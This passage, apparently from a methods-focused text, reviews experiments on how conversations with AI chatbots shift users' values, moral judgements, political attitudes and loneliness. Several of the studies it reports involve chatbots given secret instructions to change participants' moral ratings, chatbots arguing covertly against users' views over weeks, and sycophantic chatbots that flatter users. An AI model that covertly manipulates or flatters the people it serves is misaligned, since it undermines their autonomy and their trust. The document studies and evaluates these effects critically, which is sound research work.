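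Researchers can also name the standard that respondents should compare themselves with. West and colleagues recount that European American students at Berkeley rated themselves more conscientious than their Asian American classmates did, even though the European American students had lower marks. The difference disappeared when both groups compared themselves with a "typical Asian American Berkeley student". Naming a standard works only if both groups have a similar picture of the person named.

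Parallel forms are different sets of questions that measure the same thing, used so that people cannot simply repeat answers they remember. Rahman and colleagues split the 57 descriptions into three sets of 19, each with one description per value, and tried them on 100 people. Scores for the four broad groups of values on each set correlated 0.88 to 0.97 with scores on the full questionnaire. But average scores differed between sets by up to 0.37 points, about as much as the shift of 0.31 to 0.43 points that they later attributed to chatbots. If everyone had answered the sets in the same order, a difference between sets could have been mistaken for a change over time. They therefore balanced the order of the sets within every group of participants and adjusted for the set in their analysis. Parallel forms don't help, though, if people change the standard they use to answer the questions.

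The most dependable approach is to use several methods that fail in different ways, which AERA's *Researchers Urge Caution in Using Measures of Students' "Non-Cognitive" Skills* (2015) also recommends in its account of Duckworth and Yeager's review. For the pupil's study habits, evaluators could combine her self-rating, the number of hours she calls "a lot" and a record of time spent working, kept in the same way for both groups. Compared with the control group, the results might look like this:

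| Self-rating | Hours she calls "a lot" | Recorded study time | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | Higher | Higher | She works more and judges herself more strictly |
| Higher | Lower | Same | Praise has lowered her standard |
| Higher | Same | Same | She has learned the approved answer, or the record misses some of her work |
| Same | Higher | Higher | Her standard has kept pace with her effort |

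Extra methods cost money, and some add little. Lira and colleagues point out that tasks are much noisier than questionnaires and correlate only modestly with other measures of self-control. They put more trust in trained observers and experienced teachers, who can compare a young person with the hundreds of others they have seen. Averaging several measures reduces random error, but not a bias they share. If Ines, her parents and her teacher have all heard that the assistant makes pupils independent, all three may report that it did.

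### A checklist for accepting a measure

Evaluators should try a measure on a separate sample of similar people before the study begins. The numbers below are rules of thumb.

1. **Content.** Can someone match every item to the outcome statement, and every part of the outcome to at least three items?
2. **Use.** Is the score good enough for the decision that depends on it? Duckworth and Yeager warn against using current measures to compare schools or to diagnose individual pupils. A measure may still be adequate for comparing two large groups.
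3. **Reliability.** Is it at least 0.7 in people of the same age and language as the users?
4. **Relation to conduct.** Does the score predict a relevant choice or action, and does it do so better than a measure of wanting to please or of verbal ability would?
5. **Room to move.** Do fewer than 15 per cent of people start at the top or the bottom of the scale?
6. **Faking.** When a separate group tries to give the approved answers, do scores stay within about 0.5 SD of the honest ones? If not, is there a second measure that is harder to fake?
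7. **Standards.** Does the study record what people count as "a lot" or "often", or include vignettes, both before and after?
8. **Invariance.** Do the items work alike with and without the AI, and at the start and the end? If there are several forms, does their order vary equally in every group?
9. **Scores from text.** Do they agree with human readers who don't know which group a writer was in, and are the errors about the same size and direction in both groups? Do the results hold for a new topic that people write about without AI?
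10. **Disagreement.** Have the evaluators written down which measure will decide the matter if two of them point in opposite directions?

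## Testing the effect of a single conversation

Once a measure has passed these checks, the cheapest way to use it is in an experiment that takes less than an hour. Researchers question people, randomly assign some of them to talk to the AI system, and then question everyone again. Much of the evidence that AI can change attitudes comes from experiments like this.

### The procedure

1. Measure the outcome before the conversation. Random assignment makes the groups comparable without this step, but a baseline removes much of the noise. If first and last scores correlate at *r*, adjusting for the first multiplies the margin of error by √(1 − *r*²). At *r* = 0.8, that cuts the margin by 40 per cent, which would otherwise take almost three times as many participants.
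2. Assign people at random after the baseline, so that those who give up during the first questionnaire can't unbalance the groups.
3. Hold the conversation, and keep everything else the same. Rahman and colleagues opened every chat with an identical message asking what was worth weighing, so that the model could not begin by agreeing with a participant's own leaning.
4. Measure the outcome again immediately, and count who has left. If annoyed people abandon a persuasive chatbot, those who remain will look more persuaded than the whole group was. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, lost 3.5 to 5 per cent of participants at this stage, and in two of their four experiments the losses differed between groups. They recalculated the results under unfavourable assumptions about the missing people, and their main finding survived.
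5. Measure it once more, days or months later.

### What the control group does

The choice of control condition decides what the result means. Suppose pupils rate the importance of their own independence out of 100, and ratings rise by 10 points after a conversation with a new version of a careers assistant. Researchers could compare them with any of four other groups:

| What the control group does | Its own rise | Estimated effect | What the estimate measures |
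|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the questions twice, with no AI | 1 | 9 | The whole session, including time spent thinking about careers |
| Chats with an AI about pets | 2 | 8 | Discussing careers with the assistant, beyond the effect of chatting to any AI |
| Reads a fixed AI text about careers | 4 | 6 | What a conversation adds to reading |
| Discusses careers with the unmodified assistant | 7 | 3 | What the new version adds to the old one |

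All four estimates are correct, so a company could truthfully report an effect of 3 and its critics could truthfully report 9. The comparison with the unmodified assistant is the easiest to misread. If both versions had raised pupils' scores by 7 points, this comparison would give an estimated effect of zero.

Researchers can't assume that a balanced chatbot has no effect either. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 83 people discussed a topic with one of three chatbots. Opinions changed among 59 per cent of those whose chatbot always disagreed with them and 31 per cent of those whose chatbot was balanced. Because the study had no group without a chatbot, we can't tell how many of that 31 per cent would have changed their minds just by thinking for longer.

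*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used a neutral chatbot as the control to test a narrower question, the effect of framing. Its 336 participants decided whether to change American defence spending, and those who talked to a chatbot that framed the issue around particular values made different budget choices from those who talked to the neutral one. This is good evidence that framing affects people's choices, but it doesn't measure the neutral chatbot's own influence.

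Some studies also compare AI with a human alternative. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with a campaign video and an unrelated video. The chatbots raised support for letting immigrants without legal status pay in-state college fees by 20 percentage points, and the campaign video raised it by 13.5. The campaign video lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while a typical conversation had seven turns and over 600 words from the chatbot. The comparison would help a campaign choose between the two, but it doesn't show that AI makes better arguments in the same amount of time.

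### Rahman and colleagues: a shift that faded by the next task

Rahman and colleagues tested whether an assistant that takes no side can affect which values people put first. Their 200 American participants read three dilemmas, and for each one they wrote advice and filled in a different third of the Schwartz values questionnaire. Nobody used AI for the first or third dilemma. For the second, the researchers randomly assigned 50 people each to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and a control group that read a fixed text.

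The three models had the same instructions to act as a neutral "thinking partner". Participants could move on after five messages or ten minutes. The fixed text was about 350 words long, came from the same three models, and restated considerations already in the dilemma. It appeared on the same screen and under the same "thinking partner" heading.

The main score was the importance of personal values (openness to change and self-enhancement) minus that of social values (conservation and self-transcendence). Relative to the control group, it rose by 0.43 points (0.51 SD) with ChatGPT, 0.38 points (0.46 SD) with Claude and 0.31 points (0.37 SD) with Gemini. After the third dilemma, the differences from the control group were between −0.06 and +0.08 points.

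Comparing conversation with reading is a strict test, but the chat groups also spent a median of 3.7 minutes longer on the task and had to type out their thoughts. A control group that wrote about the dilemma for the same length of time without AI would show how much of the shift came from extra reflection.

Rahman and colleagues suggest that the direction of the shift reflects the individualistic leanings that audits have found in commercial models. A simpler possible explanation is that the person asking for advice in each dilemma was the one who stood to gain personally. A conversation about what that person should consider may focus on their interests whichever model is used. Researchers could test this by having the partner, the stepfather or the sibling ask for the advice instead.

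The effect faded partly because the control group moved too. On the circle of values, the chat groups were 0.36 to 0.41 points from their own starting position just after the conversation and 0.22 to 0.24 points from it after the next dilemma, so by this measure they kept nearly 60 per cent of the shift. But by then the control group had drifted 0.17 points in a broadly similar direction without any conversation, perhaps because answering repeated dilemmas causes such a drift.

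The final differences are also imprecise. With 50 people in each group, each difference has a margin of error of about 0.26 points, or 0.3 SD, so the experiment can't rule out a lasting shift of 0.15 SD, the threshold for harm in the careers assistant's outcome statement.

Still, the scores clearly fell, which suggests that the conversation changed participants' priorities at that moment but not their lasting order of values. Rahman and colleagues conclude the same, comparing the effect to a magnet briefly deflecting a compass needle. But they also cite an earlier half-hour exercise, designed to change people's values, whose effects researchers could still detect four weeks later.

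A brief shift can matter if people make a decision while it lasts. Someone who asks an assistant about a job in another city may accept the job that evening and live with the choice for years. However, the experiment provides no evidence that the shift changed which option participants recommended.

By the third dilemma, the spread of people's value profiles had narrowed by about 27 per cent in the chat groups relative to the control group, a change that the average did not show. People had become more alike in how sharply they ranked some values above others, but they had not moved towards the same ranking. About half of the difference arose because the control group had become more varied, so this result needs confirming before anyone builds on it.

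### Teng and colleagues: moral judgements two weeks later

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, by Teng and colleagues, seems to show the opposite pattern. At the University of Hong Kong, 53 people rated how immoral eight acts were, from 1 to 9. In one, a manager promotes a relative who performs badly. After each rating, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the same act again. In four of the conversations, the chatbot discussed the act, with secret instructions to change the participant's rating. In the other four, it chatted about something harmless, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Two weeks later, 47 of them rated all eight acts again.

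If the first rating was above 5, the chatbot argued for a more lenient view, and if it was below 5, for a stricter one. Only 26 of the people who returned had given a low enough rating to meet the stricter version. Their average ratings were:

| Conversation | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
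| Unrelated chat | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

The paper reports effect sizes of 0.735 to 1.576 just after the conversation, and 1.038 to 2.069 two weeks later (2.069 is from the abstract; the results section gives 2.269). These are very large for five minutes of conversation, and they are not comparable with Rahman's because the ratings were sorted into those above and below 5. Sorting narrows the spread within each set, and dividing by a narrower spread gives a larger effect size. Dividing instead by 1.30, the SD of the unsorted first ratings in the unrelated chats, gives immediate shifts of about 0.96 SD for the stricter view and 0.30 for the lenient one, and later shifts of about 1.14 and 0.41.

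The apparent growth over two weeks is weak evidence in any case, because neither change between the second and third ratings was statistically significant. The chatbot also always argued towards the middle of the scale, where regression to the mean would move ratings anyway. To check for this, Teng and colleagues looked separately at the control ratings above and below 5. Neither set moved detectably in the first five minutes, so regression doesn't easily explain the immediate effect. Over the next two weeks, though, the high control ratings fell significantly more than the ratings the chatbot had already lowered. The effect of the lenient conversations therefore shrank relative to the control condition.

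Using an unrelated chat as the control also makes it hard to distinguish the effect of persuasion from the effect of discussion itself. Any discussion of an act, even a balanced one, may lead people to reconsider an extreme rating and choose a milder one, but a chat about cats would not. A control chatbot that discussed the same acts without pushing a view would separate the two effects.

Participants also rated how much punishment each person deserved, but the effects were small and inconsistent. The overall shift was just significant after the conversation and had disappeared two weeks later. Teng and colleagues note that the chatbot's instructions concerned immorality, and that psychologists regard punishment as a separate judgement. That is reasonable, but we might expect someone who really comes to think an act less wrong to want a lighter punishment too. The study may also have been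 too small to detect the effect. After the stricter conversations, punishment ratings rose from 3.23 to 3.94, which is not trivial, but with 26 people it could be due to chance.

The title makes a claim about "moral values", but Teng and colleagues measured attitudes to particular acts, such as one manager's favouritism. They asked again about the acts people had discussed, while Rahman and colleagues asked about general priorities after a new dilemma, which may explain why the results differ. People may remember an argument about a manager for two weeks without changing how they rank fairness and loyalty.

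Small studies that find significant effects tend to overstate them, so these results need repeating with several hundred people. In a good replication, the chatbot would argue in a randomly assigned direction, and one group would discuss the acts without being pushed either way. The follow-up would include similar acts that nobody had discussed, to test whether the change extended beyond the examples.

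### Larger experiments on political issues

Political experiments have had the large samples that the study in Hong Kong lacked. Hackenburg and colleagues analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people across four experiments. In the first three, participants rated a British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader, and rated the policy again. The control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

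Compared with the control group, ordinary people acting as persuaders shifted ratings by 4.7 points, professional fundraisers by 6.9, elite competitive debaters by 8.3, and AI by about 13. The debaters, who included four world champions, had helped choose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000. After extra coaching, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them, they shifted ratings by 9.7 points.

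The AI's length and speed are a likely reason for the gap. It normally wrote nearly 300 words per message, almost instantly, while debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. In one more group, the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups, persuaders who made more factual claims shifted attitudes more, and the number of claims predicted the shift better than the number of accurate claims did. A school that measured only how far a tutor moved its pupils' opinions could therefore favor tutors that make more claims, whether or not the claims are true.

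The researchers questioned participants again five to ten months later. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

### Giving the researchers what they want

A demand effect occurs when participants guess the purpose of an experiment and give the answers they think the researchers want. The Hong Kong study was vulnerable to this because someone who rated an act, heard five minutes of argument about it and then had to rate it again could easily guess its purpose. Participants rated both chatbots as equally likeable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues concluded from this that participants were unaware of the persuasion. But people can like two chatbots equally and still notice that one was arguing with them. The weak results for punishment would also fit a demand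 effect, since participants may have changed only their rating of the act they had discussed.

Researchers can measure the effect with a choice that costs participants money. In Hackenburg and colleagues' fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI gave 21 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave 7 pence more. Participants may have given partly to please the researchers, but that pressure applied after both kinds of conversation, and the researchers had not told participants whether their partner was human. The difference of about 15 pence between the two groups is therefore more convincing than either group's difference from the control group. However, when participants received a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation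 had a detectable effect on what they gave.

Measuring behavior instead of attitudes can also reverse the ranking of systems. In Hackenburg and colleagues' petition experiments, telling the AI to provide information about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing attitudes, but the worst for getting signatures.

Waiting to measure attitudes also helps, because the wish to please a researcher should fade soon after the session. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect lasting for months is hard to explain as politeness. This is a good argument about the 1.9 points that remained, but the other 11 points could have been real changes of mind that wore off, or partly politeness.

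Another approach is to test whether an AI can both strengthen and weaken people's views. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, 1,968 people talked with GPT-4, which tried to strengthen their views, tried to weaken them, or had a non-political conversation. People became less confident in their views when the AI tried to weaken them, and the effect lasted up to 21 days. They became no more confident when it tried to strengthen them. If participants were simply reporting the change they thought was wanted, they should have moved in both directions. However, the same result could occur because people who are already confident have little room to become more so.

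Researchers can also tell participants exactly what the chatbot is trying to do. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, gave 1,500 British adults the same persuasive chatbot and varied only what they learned about it:

| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the chatbot's nature or purpose | 12.6 |
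| A label saying the content was AI-generated | 13.1 |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 |

The label made no difference, probably because 98 to 99 per cent of people in every group already knew they were talking to an AI. Revealing the chatbot's aim halved the shift. If participants had mainly wanted to give the expected answer, knowing the aim should have made that easier. But the card also revealed that the chatbot had instructions to hide its aim, and some people may have concluded that the researchers wanted to see them resist. In that case, the 6.3 points could be too low.

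All three groups talked to a persuasive chatbot, so the 12.6 points is a before-to-after change, with no control group to show how far ratings would have moved without persuasion. The difference between the cards is more reliable because participants were randomly assigned to them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also chose 60 issues on which an earlier study had found relatively strong persuasion, so the change on an average issue is likely to be smaller than 12.6 points.

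Their result seems to conflict with *Just the Facts*, which found that a warning made no detectable difference in dialogues about conspiracy theories. One possible reason is that people distrust a political campaign that hides its aims more than a chatbot that openly disputes a factual claim. Nobody has compared the two kinds of warning on the same topics.

### Influence without an instruction to persuade

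An assistant that answers a pupil's history question usually hasn't been instructed to change the pupil's opinions. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, tested whether ordinary answers could change opinions anyway. They asked 1,912 Americans to read short accounts of two events, the 1919 Seattle general strike and the 1968 student protests that led to the founding of ethnic studies departments. Some read Wikipedia's account, and others read one written by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, with either default framing or a deliberately liberal or conservative slant. All the accounts were factually accurate.

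Readers then gave their opinions on related matters, such as whether strikes are appropriate, which the researchers scored from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal):

| Account | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 SD |
| GPT-4o, liberal slant | 3.67 | 0.28 SD |
| GPT-4o, conservative slant | 3.36 | −0.13 SD |

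The default account had half the effect of the deliberately liberal one, although nobody had asked for a slant. The effect was small, and it was not significant among liberals, moderates or conservatives when Shu and colleagues analysed each group separately. They did not measure opinions beforehand, which made the comparison less precise.

Wikipedia is a sensible control because many people would otherwise read it. But it is not a neutral baseline, so the experiment shows that GPT-4o's accounts led to more liberal opinions than Wikipedia's did, not which of the two was better balanced. The choice of events also matters. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) reports that Karell told PsyPost the team would probably have found no effect with famous events such as the September 11 attacks, on which people already hold firm views. School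 pupils are learning about most historical events for the first time, so they may be more open to this influence than adults are, though the study did not include any pupils.

### From a paid session to ordinary use

These experiments show that a conversation with an AI system can change people's answers, and sometimes what they do with their money. The political results are especially well supported, because they come from thousands of people and several research teams. The experiments do not show whether ordinary use has the same effect, and running them with more people would not settle that.

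Researchers pay participants in these sessions to stay and concentrate. Hackenburg and colleagues report a median length of 14 minutes for conversations about policy, which they say would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required at least two rounds of conversation, whereas someone who receives a message from a campaign's chatbot can ignore it. Researchers also choose the topic. When Kalla and colleagues let users choose it for eight weeks, their covertly persuasive chatbot had about a tenth of the effect of a single openly persuasive conversation.

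Ordinary use could also have more influence than a single session. Rahman's participants advised strangers, but people often ask assistants about their own jobs, partners and families, and they come back the next day. A shift that fades within an hour but recurs every evening might weaken as the user gets used to the assistant, or it might gradually become habitual. Researchers have to follow the same people for weeks or months to find out which happens.

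## Running experiments that last weeks or months

Repeated use can weaken one effect of a chatbot while strengthening another. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some had a warm version that joked, claimed to have feelings and tried to befriend them, and others had a cold, formal one. In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4. Yet by the end of the month, people with the warm versions were about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI systems really are conscious. In a companion study of 1,506 people who had only one session, the warm versions made no detectable difference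 to that belief a month later.

A one-hour experiment would have overstated the first effect and missed the second. But in experiments that last several weeks, people skip sessions, turn to other assistants, drop out, or keep going only because somebody pays them. How much each problem matters depends on what the researchers compare.

### Three designs

In this table, compliance means doing what one's group is supposed to do, and attrition is the loss of participants before the end.

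| | Different versions of an assistant | An assistant or none | Paying users to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | What does this feature do to users? | What does having the assistant do? | What does continued use do to people who already have the habit? |
| Compliance | Easy for users, but the assistant has to keep behaving as intended | Some people ignore the assistant they receive | Some people lapse |
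| Other AI systems | Users get less of their assigned version | The comparison group may use them instead, which hides the effect | Researchers have to block them too |
| Attrition | Usually similar across groups, unless one version is annoying | Often uneven, because the groups have different amounts to do | Depends heavily on who gets paid what |
| Naturalness | Good if users choose when and what to ask | Good for the offer of an assistant, poor if use is compulsory | The habit is real, but the abstention is artificial |

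A company choosing between two tones of voice for its assistant needs the first design, and a school deciding whether to buy the assistant needs the second. The third is useful where nearly everyone already has an assistant, because the few non-users probably differ from users in many other ways.

### Comparing versions

Researchers like this design because everyone gets a chatbot and nobody needs to know which version it is. Dropout tends to be low and similar across versions. In Kirk's trial, 91 per cent of those who had at least one conversation reached the last one, with no difference between versions. *Tailored to you*, a five-day trial of personalised chatbots that gave relationship advice, lost just under 10 per cent of its participants, again with no detectable difference.

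The assistant, like the participants, has to stick to its assigned condition throughout the experiment. During a month of conversations, some users will ask a formal chatbot to loosen up, and a chatbot that gets its manner from written instructions may do so. Kirk and colleagues simulated such requests. Models with written instructions shifted by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a ten-point scale of warmth. With their own method, a steering vector that adds a fixed adjustment to the model's internal activity, the shift was below 0.25 points. The method requires access to the model's internals, so they had to use an open model much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Evaluators without such access can at least send the same test messages to each version every week or two and check that the replies still differ as planned.

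Versions can also differ in ways that nobody intended. As Kirk's model was made warmer, its score on a test of sycophancy rose from 37 to 89 per cent, over a slightly wider range of settings than the trial used. The trial therefore estimates the combined effect of warmth and whatever changed with it. *Tailored to you* included a version that remembered earlier conversations. After the first session, in which it had no earlier conversations to remember, its users were less inclined to take its advice than users of the ordinary version were (an effect size of 0.35). The likely cause is the extra instructions on how to personalise, which this version already had on the first day.

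Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, tried harder to isolate one feature, sycophancy. They recruited 1,400 American adults for three weeks and analysed data from 1,364. Most had twelve conversations about personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, and a fourth group had no chatbot. The topics, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, were ones where flattery could do damage. Because the underlying model flatters people by default, the neutral version needed a second step that removed validating phrases from its replies.

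People who used the sycophantic version reported less satisfaction with their real social lives than people who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.20 SD). Both groups still preferred to get advice from friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker in the sycophantic group. The groups did not differ in time spent with other people or in intellectual humility, the readiness to admit that one might be wrong. An ordinary assistant flatters more than Ibrahim's neutral version did, so comparing the sycophantic version with an ordinary assistant would probably have shown smaller differences.

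These were paid sessions with a minimum of seven turns, and participants could not switch versions as they could in ordinary life. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 other people try all three, 55 per cent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. A trial that keeps people with a challenging assistant for three weeks may therefore measure the effects of an assistant that many of them would otherwise have soon stopped using.

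Like the one-hour experiments, longer experiments that only compare versions of a chatbot can't detect effects that all the versions share. In *Tailored to you*, personalisation made little difference to most outcomes, but people in all three groups became more approving of befriending chatbots and telling them intimate things. These changes in attitude may be important, but without a group that had no chatbot, we can't tell whether five days of AI advice caused them.

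### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Kirk, Ibrahim and the personalisation researchers all made sure that participants encountered the behaviour under study. In Kalla and colleagues' experiment, whether participants encountered it depended on how they chose to use the chatbot, so the experiment is the best evidence so far on the effects of covert persuasion in something like ordinary use. Participants were randomly assigned to three groups. The first used a chatbot instructed to argue covertly against their view of an economic policy, and the second used the same chatbot without that instruction. The third also used the unmodified chatbot, then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

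The third group makes it harder to blame the small effect of covert argument on an insensitive questionnaire or unusually stubborn participants. Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by only 0.034 SD, but the open conversation moved similar people by 0.36 SD on the same issue. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the two effects were 1 and 21 percentage points.

Why was the covert effect so small? The topic may seldom have come up, or it may have come up often and the arguments may have done little each time. The average can't tell us which, because it is a product:

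$$\text{average shift} = \text{share of users who met the argument} \times \text{average shift among them}$$

| Share of users who met the argument | Shift among them that would produce 0.034 SD overall |
|---|---|
| All | 0.034 SD |
| Half | 0.068 SD |
| A quarter | 0.14 SD |
| About one in eleven | 0.36 SD, as in the open conversation |

The top and bottom rows have very different implications. If the arguments were weak, a company could make its chatbot raise the policy every day and still change few minds. If exposure was rare, making the chatbot do that would be dangerous, and so would an election campaign that got everyone asking it about the policy.

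Fading may also have contributed. The open conversation came at the end, so its effect probably had little time to fade before the last survey, whereas a covert argument could have come seven weeks earlier. If effects fade steadily at the rate found in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, with roughly 40 per cent left after a month, arguments spread evenly over eight weeks would have kept about half their effect on average by the end. In that case, even if every covert argument was initially as powerful as the open conversation, the observed average could be produced by about one user in five meeting the argument once.

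Researchers can separate these explanations with conversation logs if they also keep logs for the control group. The two chatbots behave identically until a user first mentions the policy, so the assignment can't have affected who mentions it at least once. It is therefore fair to compare only those users across the two groups, but not to compare how many times they mention the policy, since someone whose chatbot keeps disagreeing with her may drop the subject.

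Restricting the comparison in this way also makes the estimate much more precise. Suppose that Kalla's three groups were equal in size and that people's first and last answers correlated at 0.8. The margin of error on the estimate of 0.034 SD would be about 0.05 SD, small enough to make an average shift of 0.15 SD very unlikely. If one user in ten raised the topic, dividing by that share gives a shift of 0.34 SD among them, but it also increases the margin tenfold, to about 0.5 SD. Comparing only the users who raised the topic would reduce the margin to about 0.16 SD.

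Researchers could also randomise how often users encounter the chatbot's arguments. The chatbot could argue back every time the topic arose for one group, argue back on a randomly chosen half of those occasions for a second, and bring the topic up unprompted for a third. If the shift in attitudes grew with the number of arguments, rare exposure would be the better explanation for the small average shift.

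Kalla and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger AI persuasion poses to democracies, because a chatbot can't force users into an openly persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026) had already argued in a LessWrong post, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, that the strong persuasion seen in experiments was not visible in the outside world. The two claims are consistent, but nobody would notice a shift of 0.034 SD without an experiment, so the absence of visible persuasion is weak evidence about effects of that size.

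The warning about guaranteed exposure applies to values too, but the small number is harder to apply. A particular economic policy comes up in few conversations, while independence, duty and ambition bear on almost any conversation about a job, a quarrel or an essay. Ines's careers assistant can ask what she wants even if she never mentions independence. Exposure to a slant on values could therefore be close to universal, in which case rarity would not limit its effect. Each exposure may well have less effect, since values are more stable than attitudes, but we can't estimate how much less from an experiment on one policy.

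The careers assistant also differs from Kalla's chatbot in that it pushes every pupil the same way. Kalla's chatbot argued against whatever each user already believed, so it pushed supporters and opponents towards each other. A more persuasive version would have narrowed the range of opinion but might not have changed the national average.

### Why heavy use is not a dose

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 981 people used ChatGPT for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice) and one of three kinds of topic (personal, non-personal or free choice). They asked everyone to talk for at least five minutes a day. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes, which suggests that most people stopped soon after completing the required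 time.

At equal amounts of use, people who used either voice ended slightly less lonely than people who used text, and people who discussed personal topics ended slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics. The differences were 0.03 or 0.04 points on a loneliness scale from 1 to 4, where scores had a standard deviation of 0.77.

Even these small differences are hard to interpret, because they compare people at equal amounts of use. People used the expressive voice for 6.2 minutes a day and text for 4.4. Someone who spends six minutes a day typing to a chatbot is therefore probably keener on chatbots than someone who spends six minutes talking to the expressive voice. If keener people are also lonelier, text will look worse at equal minutes even if neither version affects loneliness. To find the effect of the version, researchers should compare everyone assigned to each one, however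 much they used it.

The finding that attracted most attention was that people who spent more time with the chatbot finished the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable than lighter users, even after adjusting for how lonely and sociable they had been at the start. That does not mean the extra time made them lonely, because the experiment did not assign how long each person used the chatbot. A participant whose relationship ended in the second week might both feel lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more, and her starting score would not reflect that. The first questionnaire also measures loneliness imperfectly, so of two people with the same starting score, the one who goes on to use the chatbot more may have been lonelier from the start.

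A study could easily test the causal claim by asking a random half of participants to use the assistant for five minutes a day and the other half for twenty, then comparing the halves as assigned, including everyone who ignored the request. Fang and colleagues also had no group without AI. They point out that holidays or the season could explain why loneliness and socialising both fell slightly across the whole sample over the month.

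Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, used the same trial to study whether people would turn to an AI or a human to talk about personal issues, which is closer to an attitude. Over the 28 days, preferences moved towards AI and away from humans, but only among people assigned personal topics. Both papers draw on the same 981 people, so they count as one experiment, and agreement between them is not a replication.

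Topics were assigned at random, so this result is causal, unlike the one about heavy use. It also goes beyond Shi and colleagues' earlier, shorter experiments, in which 70 per cent of people who had just spent five minutes sharing an emotional experience with an AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 46 per cent of those who had talked to a human stranger. Preferences stated right after a pleasant chat might not last until the next day. We can't tell from the month-long trial how much the AI contributed, because people who spend a month reflecting on their lives might become more open to all sorts of confidants. A group that wrote about the same topics in a diary would have tested that.

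### An assistant or none

A comparison group without an assistant is hard to run well. Ibrahim's no-AI group only filled in a survey at the beginning and another at the end, while the other groups had twelve conversations and answered questions after each. A difference between them could come from the AI, from three weeks of thinking about personal dilemmas, or from the extra questionnaires. The workload probably affects attrition too, since 10 per cent of the no-AI group failed to finish, compared with 16 per cent of the others. A better comparison group would keep a diary on the same topics and answer the same surveys.

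Kirk and colleagues also compared a month of conversations with a single one. People who talked about politics for a month reported better emotional health than people who talked to the chatbot once, but people who talked about their feelings for a month did not. However, the researchers did not randomly assign people to the long or the short study. People who sign up for four weeks of daily sessions may lead steadier lives than those who sign up for two sittings, so this comparison is only suggestive.

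Then there is the problem that complicated the federal trial of character programmes: the comparison group may already be doing much the same thing. Suppose a school gives half its pupils a careers assistant and 80 per cent of them use it, while 50 per cent of the other half ask ChatGPT the same sort of thing. If using either one shifts a pupil's priorities by 0.15 SD, the groups will differ by

$$(0.80 - 0.50) \times 0.15 = 0.045 \text{ SD}$$

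Detecting a difference of 0.045 SD takes about eleven times as many pupils as detecting 0.15 SD. The smaller figure is still the right one if the school wants to know what buying the assistant would change. To estimate the effect of using an assistant, researchers can divide 0.045 SD by the 30-percentage-point gap in use, which gives 0.15 SD. This works only if the offer affects pupils solely through use, and the result applies only to pupils whose use depended on the offer. Those who would have asked ChatGPT anyway might react differently.

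A big advantage of offering people an assistant, rather than requiring them to use it, is that they use it as they normally would. If researchers pay for each conversation, they measure the effect of a paid task rather than of ordinary use.

### Paying users to stop

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who already used ChatGPT habitually and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Most used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks. The one-day group is a good comparison because both groups had agreed to give something up and could guess that the study was about life without AI.

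To keep participants from using AI, the researchers used a browser extension that blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for new messages, including those sent from a phone. They relied on participants' own reports for other assistants used on a phone. Among those who finished, 81 per cent of the two-week group abstained completely, compared with 92 per cent of the one-day group.

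The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 SD. They also saw more people in person and reported more support from others. About 8 per cent described asking friends, relatives or colleagues instead of an AI for help. Emotional state and general well-being did not change detectably.

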